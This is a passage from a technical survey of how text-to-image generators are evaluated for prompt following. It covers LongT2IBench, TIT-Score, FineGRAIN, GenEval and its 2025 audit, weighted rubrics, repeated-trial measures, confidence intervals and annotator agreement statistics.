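For *LongT2IBench*, Yang, Gu and colleagues collected 3,000 prompts averaging 82 words and about 14,000 images made from them. GPT-4 turned each prompt into a graph of entities, attributes and relations, and people corrected it. One prompt describes lanterns hanging from branches in a garden at sunset. "Lanterns" is an entity, and "hang from" is a relation that links it to "branches". Annotators then marked whether each element matched the image. If an entity was missing, they didn't have to judge its attributes and relations. The score is the share of elements that match.

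The researchers used these human scores to test automatic ones. The table shows rank correlations for prompts of three lengths. HPSv2 is a reward model.

| Method | 30–50 words | 70–90 words | Over 110 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| VQAScore | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| HPSv2 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| LongT2IExpert | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The researchers also made their own judge, LongT2IExpert, by training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on their annotations. It checks the entities first, then the attributes and relations of those that are present, and finally gives a score and a list of what matched and what didn't. Its training gave it an advantage over the others in the table, but three older scorers given the same training reached overall correlations of only 0.41 to 0.44, compared with 0.56 for LongT2IExpert. On the longest prompts, LongT2IExpert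 was only slightly ahead of Q-Eval-Score, an existing scorer that reached 0.42 without that training.

LongT2IExpert's list is less reliable than its score. The model correctly identified 60.7% of the elements that matched the image but only 25.8% of those that didn't, which are the ones someone needs to know about to fix the image. The general models in the comparison, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better overall at finding mismatches, but those models are now old.

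Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *TIT-Score*, take a different approach that needs no list of requirements. A vision-language model describes the image in words, and an embedding model turns the description and the prompt into two vectors. The score is the cosine between them:

TIT-Score = cos(prompt, description of the image)

This calculation is almost the same as CLIPScore, except that both vectors come from text and the embedding model can handle long passages. In a second version, a language model compares the two texts instead.

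In 2023, before the approach had this name, TIFA tested several methods that captioned the image and compared the caption with the prompt. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings, about the same as CLIPScore. The captions were too short and might describe a detailed scene as just a field with trees. Today's models can write a full description.

Wang and colleagues tested TIT-Score on 200 prompts averaging over 250 words. Thirteen generators made an image for each prompt, and people compared the images in pairs. Over the 12,832 pairs in which people preferred one image, the methods picked the same one this often:

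| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 48.5% |
| VQAScore | 58.2% |
| Best earlier method (a judge trained for the task) | 59.2% |
| TIT-Score, description by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% |
| TIT-Score, best version with a language model | 66.5% |

Choosing at random would match people's preferences on 50% of pairs, so CLIPScore is useless here, and even the best method disagrees with people on one pair in three. Averaging scores over many images improves agreement. TIT-Score's ranking of the 13 generators had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, but CLIPScore ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 second, while people ranked it twelfth.

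The researchers also asked the vision-language models to grade each image directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 56.5% of pairs, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL agreed on only 4.1%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that direct grading is unstable, but ties are a more likely explanation. A judge that gives both images the same grade picks neither, which would fit Lin's observation that models give most images a similar grade. If a judge really preferred the wrong image 96% of the time, reversing its choices would produce a nearly perfect scorer.

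Describing the image first adds a source of error, because a description that leaves out the lanterns lowers the score even when the lanterns are in the picture. Like CLIPScore, the cosine doesn't show which requirement failed, although a person can read the description to look for the failure.

### Sorting failures by type

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) designed a judge to recognize specific types of failure. They identified 27, including wrong counts, colors on the wrong objects, distorted limbs, broken physics, ignored negations, and misspelled text of various lengths. For each type, they wrote 25 to 30 prompts likely to cause it, then used five open generators to make more than 3,750 images from the prompts.

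Each prompt belongs to a single type, and the judge checks only for that type of failure. If the bicycle prompt were a counting prompt, an image with two cows would fail, but the judge would not check whether the cows were plastic. The method is therefore better suited to comparing a generator's weaknesses than to checking that an image meets an entire prompt.

A language model first fills in a question template for the type of failure. The counting template repeats "Count how many [object] are there?" three times. A vision-language model then answers the question from the image. Finally, the language model compares the answer with the prompt and returns a verdict, a score for ranking images and an explanation. In one case, a sign was supposed to read "Each stone, each artifact tells a story of a time long past". According to the explanation, the wording had changed and the words "story"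 and "art" had been added.

The researchers don't show the prompt to the vision-language model because, when they did, the model became more likely to confirm that the image matched for certain types of failure. It also tended to overlook distorted bodies, and sometimes described them as optical illusions. VQAScore is vulnerable to this problem because its question contains the whole prompt. TIFA's yes/no questions reveal part of the prompt, but its multiple-choice questions don't indicate which answer is expected.

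One prompt describes a person hitting a drum that has sand on it. Only one of the five images showed the sand flying up, and it was the only one FineGRAIN passed. VQAScore gave that image 0.909, lower than the 0.967 and 0.954 it gave two incorrect images. FineGRAIN checked whether a physical effect was missing, whereas VQAScore's question mentioned only a person, a drum and sand, which could all be present without the sand flying up.

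FineGRAIN's judgments matched people's 67.4% of the time on average, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore with a cut-off of 0.9. VQAScore's agreement with people was highest for colors, at 84%, and below 30% for written text. FineGRAIN came close to human performance on counting and long text, but its judgments differed from people's on more than half of the surreal images, where Hayes and colleagues say the right answer is less objective.

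These averages need a baseline, such as a judge that fails every image. People failed about two-thirds of the images in the dataset, so this judge would have matched them about 67% of the time, which is almost exactly FineGRAIN's average. It would have matched them perfectly in the counting and long-text categories, where people failed every image. Hayes and colleagues mention keeping only prompts that at least one generator got right and at least one got wrong. That would lower the baseline, but it would also remove the counting and long-text prompts, for which they report results.

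## Turning many verdicts into one score

Verdicts on individual requirements can be combined into a score by calculating either the share of requirements met or the share of prompts followed in full. Suppose a generator makes 100 images from prompts with seven requirements each and gets exactly one requirement wrong in every image. It has met 600 of 700 requirements, or 86%, but followed none of the prompts in full. A generator that makes 86 perfect images and 14 that meet no requirements has also met 86% of the requirements, but it has followed 86% of the prompts in full.

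The requirement-level rate is the same for both because it ignores how the failures are distributed among the images. The whole-prompt rate, however, barely separates poor generators. In the human study for GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL met 45.3% of requirements and the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 met 33.7%, but their whole-prompt rates were only 4.3% and 2.5%. Both rates come from the same verdicts, so reporting both requires no extra judging.

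Conditional requirements have to be scored differently. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, leaves them out of both rates when the condition doesn't arise. If the harbour prompt includes the rule about prices and the guarantee, that rule doesn't apply to a description with no price. Leaving it out, a description with a comma but no price scores three out of four, or 75%. Counting it as met would credit the model for something it didn't have to do and raise the score to four out of five, or 80%.

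### From 85% of requirements to 36% of prompts

The best rates in the GenEval 2 study were 85.3% of requirements and 35.8% of whole prompts, both from Qwen-Image with expanded prompts. Most of that gap is arithmetic. If every requirement has the same chance *p* of success, and success on one says nothing about success on another, the chance of meeting all *n* is

P(all *n* met) = *p*ⁿ

At 85.3%, that is 62% for a prompt with three requirements and 20% for one with ten. GenEval 2 has equal numbers of prompts at each length from three to ten, so the expected whole-prompt rate is

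(0.853³ + 0.853⁴ + … + 0.853¹⁰) ÷ 8 ≈ 38%

That is close to the 35.8% that people found. The match is less impressive when the prompts are separated by length, which the results for unexpanded prompts make possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met 84.4% of the requirements in those prompts:

| Requirements in the prompt | Predicted whole-prompt rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 51% | 58% |
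| 5 | 43% | 42% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 31% | 18% |
| 8 | 26% | 20% |
| 9 | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |

Each row covers 50 images. For prompts with up to six requirements, the calculation predicts 95 fully correct images out of 200, and the actual number was 97. For longer prompts, it predicts 48, but the actual number was 27.

The calculation can be too high or too low. It is too low when failures cluster in the same images. For example, an image with no bicycles fails four requirements of the bicycle prompt at once, so those four failures spoil one image instead of up to four. If all the failures fell in images that got nothing right, the whole-prompt rate would equal the requirement-level rate.

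Raising the average pass rate to the power of the number of requirements gives an estimate of the share of outputs that meet all of them. This estimate is too high when meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet, because the failures then spread over more outputs. It is also too high when some requirements are harder than others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 99.0% of objects right, 91.4% of attributes, 70.1% of counts and 70.2% of positions. The bicycle prompt has two objects, two attributes, two counts and one position, so its average is 84.5%, almost the same as the overall rate. Multiplying the seven separate rates gives 28%, while 0.845⁷ gives 31%.

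That explains only a small part of the shortfall on long prompts. The rest probably occurs because each requirement gets harder to meet as the prompt grows. Kamath and colleagues note that many attribute errors come from attaching an attribute to the wrong object, which can't happen in a prompt with one object.

Better evidence for this explanation comes from text generation. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible requirements, all checked by programs. They predicted the whole-prompt success rate by multiplying the success rates of the individual requirements. For ten requirements, the prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average when they used rates measured with each requirement alone, but by only two points when they used rates measured with each alongside nine others. It was therefore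 reasonable here to treat the requirements as independent, but wrong to assume that each is as easy to meet alongside others as alone.

The change can be drastic. In the same researchers' coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%. (Both models date from 2024.)

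Mistakes by the judge compound too. If a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of requirements and its errors are independent, it will pass an output that meets all ten of its requirements only 60% of the time. A lenient judge raises the score instead. When Harada and colleagues replaced their programs with GPT-4o as a judge, the whole-prompt rate for five requirements rose from 57.4% to 81.5%. The gap widened as they added requirements, reaching 21.3% with the programs and 65.7% with GPT-4o.

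### Weights, penalties and gates

Both rates treat all requirements as equally important. A rubric can instead weight them, so that missing the main subject lowers the score more than missing a background detail. It can also subtract points for faults that the prompt never mentioned, such as a wheel that passes through its own support. Finally, it can make a requirement a gate, so that failing it caps the whole score or sets it to zero. The hundred words about the weather that met three of the four harbour requirements would score 75% by simple counting, but zero if "is a product description" were a gate. The whole-prompt rate makes every requirement a gate, and Soft-TIFA's geometric mean is a less strict version of this.

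Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, used weights and penalties to compare four commercial image systems. They took 7,009 written descriptions of photographs, had a language model rate how hard each would be to generate, and used 48 of those with the highest rating as prompts. Each image gets

score = max(0, (points earned − points lost) ÷ points possible) × 100

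One prompt describes a green mailbox shaped like a car, on a snowy road, with four large tires and a sign giving its address. This is how FLUX.2's image did:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mailbox looks like a car | +10 | Not met | 0 |
| The mailbox is green | +7 | Met | 7 |
| The sign reads exactly "1118 PRINTERY RD." | +10 | Met | 10 |
| A green metal frame is visible underneath | +5 | Met | 5 |
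| There are exactly four wheels | +8 | Met | 8 |
| The tires are black with yellow centers | +4 | Met | 4 |
| There is snow on both sides of the road | +7 | Met | 7 |
| Blurred buildings appear on the right | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Fault: broken geometry | −6 | Present | −6 |
| Fault: extra people, vehicles, signs or text | −5 | Present | −5 |
| Fault: garbled address | −6 | Present | −6 |
| Fault: cloned parts | −4 | Absent | 0 |
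| Fault: inconsistent lighting | −3 | Absent | 0 |
| Fault: colors bleeding between parts | −3 | Absent | 0 |

The image earned 44 of 54 possible points and lost 17 to faults, which leaves 27. Its score is 27/54, or 50 out of 100.

Other rules would give the same verdicts very different scores. The image met seven of the eight requirements, so counting them equally would give it 88%. Using the weights but no penalties would give it 44/54, or 81%. If an image passed only by meeting every requirement, this one would fail. If the car shape were a gate, meaning that missing it sets the whole score to zero, the image would get zero.

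Penalties also mix instruction following with image quality. The faults on this list add up to 27 points, so an image that met all eight requirements but had every fault would also score 50. A reader couldn't tell from that score whether the system had failed to follow the prompt or drawn the image badly.

Another problem is that two verdicts on the sign contradict each other. The image earned ten points for getting the address exactly right and lost six for garbling it. Abdoli and colleagues designed the criteria so that no fact would count twice, but the address affected the score twice. If the address is right, the image should score 33/54, or 61. If it is wrong and the error counts once, the image should score 23/54, or 43.

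### A different rubric for every system

The bigger flaw in this study is that it didn't score the systems on the same rubric. GPT-5.4-Pro looked at each image and wrote a new rubric for it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then gave the verdicts. Using two models meant that neither applied criteria it had written. Seeing the image let GPT-5.4-Pro describe faults that were plausible in that picture.

Abdoli and colleagues state that the requirements taken from the prompt, and their weights, were the same for every system, but their examples contradict this. The mailbox's metal frame was worth five points for FLUX.2 and four for Ideogram 3.0. Another prompt was for four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8. Hunyuan 3.0 lost ten points for getting the numbers wrong, while Ideogram lost nine and Gemini 3 Pro Image lost eight.

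Differences of a point or two would mostly cancel out over 48 prompts if they were random. The fault criteria are more worrying, because the writer chose which ones to include after seeing the picture. A writer that notices a mangled hand may well add a criterion about hands or give it a heavier penalty, so a system with more visible defects could also face a harsher test. The researchers acknowledge that the writer might adjust its criteria to the picture, and they didn't check the scores against human graders.

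It would be fairer to write one rubric per prompt before generating any images, and to apply a fixed list of faults with fixed penalties to every system. This would lose some detail about individual images, but that detail is more useful for explaining a score than for comparing scores.

### The same request more than once

Abdoli and colleagues graded one image per prompt from each system. Generators are usually somewhat random, so a second attempt could turn out differently. A user who relies on a system every day cares whether it succeeds every time.

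A measure called pass^k addresses this. The evaluator runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The task's score is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. A task with six successes in eight attempts contributes 15/28, or 54%, to pass^2. The similarly named pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), which gives agents 25 banking tasks, the model Sol succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 80% of tasks and all eight times on 32%.

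Repeating a prompt tests only the effect of chance. Dong and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, also varied the prompts. Their benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 groups of ten prompts. Each group contains an original IFEval prompt and nine variants that a language model wrote, three of each kind:

- Rephrasings ask for the same thing in other words.
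- Distractors add a compatible requirement that doesn't count towards the score.
- Reconfigurations change a detail of the requirement or the task. For example, a blog post about sleep with "at least 400 words" becomes one with "around 450 words".

A checking model that had the verifiers' code in its prompt screened the variants. On 3,000 prompts with deliberately planted errors, it caught all but three. The measure, reliable@k, is strict:

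reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all *k* prompts in a group, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the average over the groups.

| Model | IFEval | IFEval++ (reliable@10) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Of the 46 models, GPT-5 had the smallest drop and Qwen3-0.6B the largest. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th among the open models on IFEval and seventh on IFEval++.

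Some drop is inevitable because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5's failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰, or 66%, of the time. Its actual rate of 78.4% is higher because its failures cluster in certain groups, the opposite of what happened with long prompts in GenEval 2.

To separate chance from sensitivity to the prompt, Dong and colleagues also gave four models each original prompt ten times. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten attempts on 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% when the ten prompts were different. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.0% with repeated prompts and 58.8% with different ones. Varying the prompts therefore lowers the score more than chance alone does.

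Rewording seems to cause less of the inconsistency than other changes to the prompt. Llama passed an original and all three rephrasings in 88.9% of groups, but an original and all three distractor versions in only 80.0%. The figure for reconfigurations was 80.6%, though some of these are harder tasks, since "around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400". A low reliable@10 is evidence that a model handles similar requests unevenly, but not that paraphrase easily confuses it.

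When models must pass every variant, scores fall much more for some types of requirement than for others. Across six strong models, the average score fell by 3.1 points for giving the text a title and by 41 points, from 79.7% to 38.7%, for writing entirely in capitals.

Reliability improves if a program can check the output before the user sees it. Qwen3-4B scored only 52.5% with a single response per prompt, but it beat Llama's single-response score when the researchers sampled three responses and counted the prompt as passed if any succeeded. This method works only for requirements that a program can check.

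### What 48 prompts can establish

A score on a set of prompts is an estimate of how the generator would do on other prompts of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to say how far off it might be. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts,

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

95% range = *p* ± 1.96 × standard error

People graded 400 pictures that Qwen-Image made from expanded prompts, and 35.8% met every requirement. The standard error is 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 41%. The independence calculation gives 38%, which is inside that interval, so the data for all lengths together don't rule it out.

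The formula assumes that verdicts are independent. Those 400 images have about 2,600 requirements, but verdicts on the same image tend to be correlated, so using 2,600 as *n* would make the range too narrow. Miller's correction for grouped data tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. The 5,410 prompts in IFEval++ likewise form 541 independent groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for rewordings by resampling whole questions, and cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

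Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that ranges of this kind are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred prompts. In the extreme case, where a generator passes all 48 of its prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the generator could never fail. But a generator that fails 6% of the time would still pass all 48 about one time in twenty.

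In the mailbox study, Gemini 3 Pro Image averaged 84.8, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 65.7 and Hunyuan 63.3. To compare two systems that received the same prompts, Miller recommends subtracting one score from the other on each prompt and working with the differences:

standard error of the gap = (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ √*n*

Taking the difference between two generators' scores on each prompt removes the noise from some prompts being harder for both. With 48 prompts, an average gap of 2.5 points is statistically significant only if these differences have a standard deviation below about 8.8 points.

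Abdoli and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of the gap, but two of their examples are enough to show that the range for Gemini's lead includes zero. Gemini scored 100 on the mailbox prompt and 43.8 on the swimmers, while FLUX.2 scored 50 and 85.5. Even if the gap were the same on all the other 46 prompts, those two would push the standard deviation to about 9.5 points, and the range would run from −0.2 to 5.2 points. The true range must be wider. With a standard deviation of 20 points, which seems more realistic, it would run from about −3 to 8.

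So the study doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro Image follows these prompts better than FLUX.2. It doesn't show that they are equal either, because a real advantage of several points in either direction would fit the data. Miller also gives the sample size needed to detect a gap reliably. With the usual settings (an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm), it is

*n* = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences)² ÷ gap²

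For a gap of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 20, that is about 500 prompts. More images per prompt would help a little, but would reduce only the noise from the generator's own randomness. In an example of Miller's with pass-or-fail scores, a second attempt per question reduces the variance by a third, and no number of attempts reduces it by more than two-thirds.

The 48 prompts are enough to detect the larger gaps. FLUX.2 beat Ideogram by 16.6 points, which would be compatible with no difference only if the standard deviation were about 59 points. Scores would have to be almost all 0 or 100 to vary that much. Comparing every pair of the four systems takes six comparisons, which raises the odds that one of them looks significant by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this automatically, and a gap of 16.6 points would very probably remain significant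 after the correction.

These ranges don't account for bias in the grading. The grading model belongs to the same family as Gemini 3 Pro Image. If it scored that model two or three points too high, adding prompts would narrow the range around the wrong score.

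## Testing the scoring method against human judgement

Researchers check a grader for bias by comparing its scores with human judgements. They recruit annotators, choose a question to ask them about each image, and measure how well the annotators agree with one another, and then how well the grader agrees with them.

*GenEval* (2023), which checks images with an object detector, compared its results with human judgements of 1,200 images. Five crowdworkers per image listed the objects they recognized, gave the number, color and position of those named in the prompt, and rated the overall match from 1 to 4. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% of images, and GenEval's results matched annotators' judgements on 83%. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval's results matched theirs 91% of the time.

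Those figures are less impressive when compared with CLIPScore's. CLIPScore can ignore word order, yet it reached 80% agreement on all the images and 87% on the unanimous ones. Percentage agreement can therefore make a weak scorer look almost as good as a better one.

### Agreement, chance and rank

Percentage agreement is the share of images on which two verdicts match. It depends heavily on how many images pass. Suppose people and a scorer judge the same 100 images:

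| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 88 | 6 |
| Scorer fails | 4 | 2 |

The scorer and the human judges agree on 90 of the 100 images, but the scorer flagged only two of the eight that people judged bad. A scorer that passed every image would agree with people on 92.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

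Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if people and the scorer kept their pass rates but gave verdicts at random. The scorer passes 94% of images and people pass 92%, so *p*ₑ = 0.94 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.08, or 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. The scorer that passes everything has a kappa of 0. If people and the scorer had each passed half the images, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

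In a medical example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the 53 matching verdicts were "yes". When the matching verdicts were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", the same 88% agreement gave a kappa of 0.77. A low kappa can therefore mean that the sample had too few failures to test the scorer, and the four counts in the table are more informative than percent agreement or kappa alone.

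Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of annotators, for missing answers and for rating scales:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

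Rank correlation compares orderings instead of verdicts. For Spearman's version, let *d* be the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* the number of items. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Kendall's tau counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Both measures ignore the size of the scores, so a scorer that gave every generator 20 points too few would still have a perfect rank correlation.

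### The question put to the annotators

People often disagree about images too. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), agreement between raters (alpha) on how well images matched their prompts ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 across several sets of prompts. Some of that disagreement comes from the question the raters are asked.

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tested how much the question matters. They assembled 2,000 prompts, taking half from existing collections and writing the other half, mostly with a language model, to cover 12 skills such as counting and rendering text. Four generators made images from the prompts, and people judged the images in four ways:

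- They rated the match from 1 to 5.
- They marked each word of the prompt as matching the image or not.
- They answered yes/no questions generated by the DSG method.
- They saw two images side by side and chose the one that matched the prompt better.

This produced about 108,000 annotations and took 2,675 hours. The table shows average scores on the prompts from existing collections, on a scale from 0 to 1. The side-by-side task has no such average.

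| Generator | Word by word | Rating from 1 to 5 | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes second with the first two methods and last with the third. The reversal is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat Imagen on word-by-word marks and ratings, but Imagen beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on questions and side-by-side choices. Two teams could therefore test the same generators on the same prompts, analyse the results correctly and reach opposite conclusions because they used different methods.

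Raters' uncertainty may explain part of this. "Unsure" made up 44% of the word-by-word marks for Imagen but only 13% of those for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the results depend heavily on how each method treats an unsure answer.

The generators' ranking also depended on the prompts. On the 1,000 prompts written to cover particular skills, Imagen beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 under all four methods, and Muse replaced SDXL as the generator with the highest averages.

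The choice of human task also changed which automatic metric looked best. On the skill prompts, DSG had a rank correlation of 0.45 with people's 1-to-5 ratings, while PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP, had 0.25. But in side-by-side comparisons, PyramidCLIP picked the image people preferred 70.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for DSG. DSG probably gives many pairs of images the same score, so it can't pick a winner in those cases.

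Wiles and colleagues also propose a metric that generates a question for each word that a picture can show, discards questions unrelated to the prompt, and uses the judge's probabilities. With a Gemini model as the judge, it correlated best with all three kinds of individual judgment on both sets of prompts. VQAScore, with the same judge, narrowly beat it on one of the two side-by-side tests.

Annotators agreed most when they judged an image in parts, using word-by-word marks or questions. Alpha, which measures agreement, was between 0.57 and 0.82 for these two methods and between 0.36 and 0.78 for ratings. For side-by-side choices, it was below 0.5 in six of 12 comparisons. Yet the two most consistent methods gave conflicting results for Imagen. Annotators can answer a question consistently even when it is the wrong question to ask.

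The methods conflicted less often when the researchers kept only prompts on which annotators tended to agree. On the remaining skill prompts, all four methods ranked the generators consistently. However, this filter removes prompts such as "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", which annotators can judge only if they know what the Scottish soft drink looks like.

Another solution is to give annotators the missing information. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked six people about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products. The annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time, but only 2.5% of the time when they saw three reference pictures beside each image.

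The same researchers found that the best question to ask annotators depends on the requirement. For text inside an image, alpha was 0.63 when annotators gave one yes/no verdict, 0.81 when they used a five-point scale, and 0.89 when they marked each word. Annotators can easily mark one misspelled word on a sign, even when they find it hard to pass or fail the whole sign. All six annotators had postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning, so crowdworkers might agree less.

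### The audit of GenEval

A scorer that agrees with human judgement when first tested may not agree later. GenEval's 83% agreement was measured on photographs and on images from generators released by 2023, but developers kept using the benchmark to promote new generators for years. Kamath and colleagues published an audit of it in December 2025.

Eight generators released between 2022 and 2025 each made an image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Six of them also made a second set from prompts that a language model had expanded. Three people judged every image in the resulting 14 sets, which gave 553 × 14 × 3 = 23,226 annotations, and the majority verdict counted.

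| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score | Gap | Gap with expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
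| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% on GenEval and 93.1% with human judges. This 17.7-point gap is several times the two- or three-point gain that papers usually report for a new generator. Gemini also ranked third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, but first with human judges.

Rank correlation does little to reveal this. Across the eight generators, Spearman's ρ between the two columns of scores is 0.90. For the six generators with expanded prompts, it falls to 0.09, but the human ranking of those six isn't reliable either. People passed between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from each of the top four, and differences that small could easily be noise. GenEval is saturated, with even Flux.1-dev, which dates from August 2024, among those four.

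The 83% agreement in 2023 was measured image by image, while the gap of 17.7 points in 2025 is a difference between total scores. A scorer can disagree with people about many images and still produce an accurate total if its wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. That roughly happened with Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose total was only 2.4 points too high. Gemini produced few bad images, so there could be few wrong passes to offset the wrong failures. GenEval must have disagreed with people on at least 17.7% of Gemini's images, so it agreed on at most 82.3%. A scorer that passed every image would have agreed with people on 93.1%.

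The annotators' rules could explain part of the gap, but they can't easily explain why it grew, because they were the same for every generator. Kamath and colleagues told the annotators to accept "above" if it was true either in the three-dimensional scene or on the flat picture, whereas GenEval compares only flat boxes.

### Why scorers drift

Benchmark drift is the growing gap between an automatic score and human judgment as generators change while the scorer stays the same. Kamath and colleagues attribute it to a change in the generated images. GenEval's detector learned from photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. It recognized a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it labeled a table drawn by Bagel as a bench and failed the image. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labeled the toothbrush as a bird,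 probably because it had learned that birds appear in the sky and toothbrushes in bathrooms.

There is also a simpler cause, which would operate even if the detector handled new images as well as old ones. Let *h* be the share of images that people pass, *a* the share of good images that the scorer wrongly fails, and *b* the share of bad images that it wrongly passes. Then

reported score = *h* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*) × *b*

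Suppose *a* and *b* are both 15% for every generator. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, where *h* is 42.5%, the formula gives 44.8%, the same score GenEval reported. For Gemini, where *h* is 93.1%, it gives 80.2%, which is 12.9 points below *h*. On the original prompts, the formula comes within 2.5 points of GenEval's reported score for six of the eight generators. The exceptions are Flux.1-dev and Gemini, which GenEval scored lower than the formula predicts.

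Much of the drift in GenEval may therefore have come from generators improving while the scorer's error rates stayed the same. The audit's totals can't separate this from a change in the error rates themselves. Either way, a GenEval leaderboard underrates generators more as they improve.

Later evidence also suggests that GenEval fails some correct images. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images follow prompts more closely, had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 of its images that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be correct. The recheck used a model instead of human raters. It also covered only failed images, so it doesn't show how many incorrect images GenEval passed.

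Scorers that ask a vision-language model about the image can drift too, since that model also learned from images made before its release. VQAScore's weaker agreement with people on generators newer than its judge is an example. That result comes from the AUROC (the chance of ranking a good image above a bad one), which is a fairer test than a total score because it doesn't depend directly on how many images pass. Newer judges did better on the same images:

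| Judge | Released | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 83.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 85.2% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 90.5% | 94.4% |

These figures are for expanded prompts and the geometric-mean version of Soft-TIFA. Unfamiliar images may not be the only reason VQAScore does worse on newer generators. Those generators probably make subtler mistakes, such as drawing six cows instead of seven, which are harder to catch in any style of image.

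### Audits, fixed judges and fresh prompts

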